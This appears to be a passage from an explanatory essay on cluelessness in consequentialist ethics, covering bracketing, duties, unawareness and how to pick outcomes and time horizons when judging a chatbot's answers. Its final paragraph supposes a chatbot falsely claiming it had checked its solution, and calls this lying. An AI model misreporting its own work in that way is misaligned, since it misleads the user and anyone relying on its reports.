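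Bottom-up bracketing can reject an act that is certain to do more good. Suppose a flood plan would lower Carla's wellbeing by 1 unit. If the river floods, the plan raises Dev's wellbeing by 10 and lowers Ines's by 8. If it doesn't, the plan raises Ines's by 10 and lowers Dev's by 8. Total wellbeing rises by 1 either way. But if the probability of a flood could be anything from 10% to 90%, it is unclear whether the plan is good for Dev, and the same is true of Ines. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets them both aside and rejects the plan because of Carla's loss.

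The "top-down" version of bracketing avoids this mistake by looking for the largest groups for which one act is clearly better. Here that group is all three people, so the top-down version accepts the plan. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version, while *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), defends the bottom-up one. Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues respond with a rule for series of choices that stops people from making trades around the circle that leave them worse off.

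Another option is to rely on duties that don't depend on results, such as telling the truth. These can guide us even if we know nothing about the future, but not if we just add their value to an estimate of the consequences. In the charity example, the value of bednets minus the value of a wish ranges from −66 to 9. If you had promised to donate to bednets, and keeping the promise were worth 5, the range would become −61 to 14, and the choice would still be unclear. A duty can decide the choice if it takes priority over consequences, or if we set aside the consequences we can't judge.

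Our ignorance doesn't show that consequences are unimportant, either. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that this ignorance should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a world outside our minds.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The examples so far have involved outcomes that we can at least describe. Philosophers call it "unawareness" when we have not thought of some possible outcomes or can describe them only vaguely. Steele and Stefánsson's book *Beyond Uncertainty* is about how to reason in such cases.

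DiGiovanni argues in *Cluelessness* (2026) that unawareness leaves us without an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. To justify a preference, we would need grounds for expecting that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would share it, and DiGiovanni thinks our picture of those consequences is too vague to provide them. This conclusion applies only to impartial concern for everyone affected, so honesty and compassion can still guide us.

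DiGiovanni argues that discovering one new consideration should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so we can't just extend the symmetry reply and assume that an outcome nobody has thought of is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose you persuade people to eat less beef for the sake of animals, then learn that they partly replace it with chicken. Because chickens are much smaller than cows, more animals may now suffer. After several such surprises, it is hard to insist that the remaining unknowns balance exactly.

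*Unawareness as a computational constraint* uses chess to argue that we can still act on our best guess. A beginner may capture a pawn without noticing that this loses the game. Chess programs also miss things, but they estimate how much they have probably missed and use the estimate to decide when to stop searching. This is a good model for decisions that give us feedback, because a chess program's designers can check its estimates against the results of millions of games. We can't check estimates of a donation's total consequences this way, because nobody has ever observed them.

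### The time horizon for an AI's answer

The same problem arises when we judge an AI's answer by its results. A chatbot that persuades someone to go to bed earlier may change which child they conceive, and nobody can follow all the effects of that. Anyone judging the answer therefore has to specify which outcomes count and over what period.

Suppose Jonas asks a chatbot for help with mathematics homework due tomorrow. The chatbot can give him the full solution or a series of hints. The numbers in the table are invented.

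| When we look | Outcome | Full solution | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | Time spent | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Tomorrow | Homework mark | 95% | 80% |
| In two months | Exam mark | 58% | 70% |
| In thirty years | Career, family and effects on others | Unknown | Unknown |

The full solution is better by the first two measures and worse by the third. We can't determine from these figures which measure matters most, because that is a value judgment. Jonas's teacher may care only about the exam, while Jonas may need the extra 70 minutes to look after his sister. A developer who measures only whether students are satisfied that evening has already made this value judgment.

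The horizon should at least be late enough to include the effects we have good reason to expect, even if they are expensive to measure. A study that ended after a week would miss Jonas's exam. Beyond the horizon, we can ignore the effects of his going to bed at a different time, because they are as likely to be good as bad. We can't say the same about the effects of giving millions of students full solutions. They might learn less mathematics or spend the time saved on something more useful, and either effect could last for decades. Exam marks don't settle this question, and anyone who bases a verdict on them should acknowledge that.

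A date alone may be a poor cutoff for deciding which effects to count. Kollin and colleagues note that we can be more clueless about some early effects than about later ones. If a chatbot recommends a fixed-rate mortgage, we can calculate the borrower's payment in 25 years to the cent but may have no idea whether they will still want the house next year. It makes more sense to count the payments for the whole term and leave out the borrower's future tastes than to ignore everything after the first year.

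It is best to choose the outcomes and the horizon, like the default output, before seeing the results. Some faults can be judged without a horizon. If the chatbot falsely told Jonas that it had checked its solution, we could criticise it for lying without waiting for his exam results.
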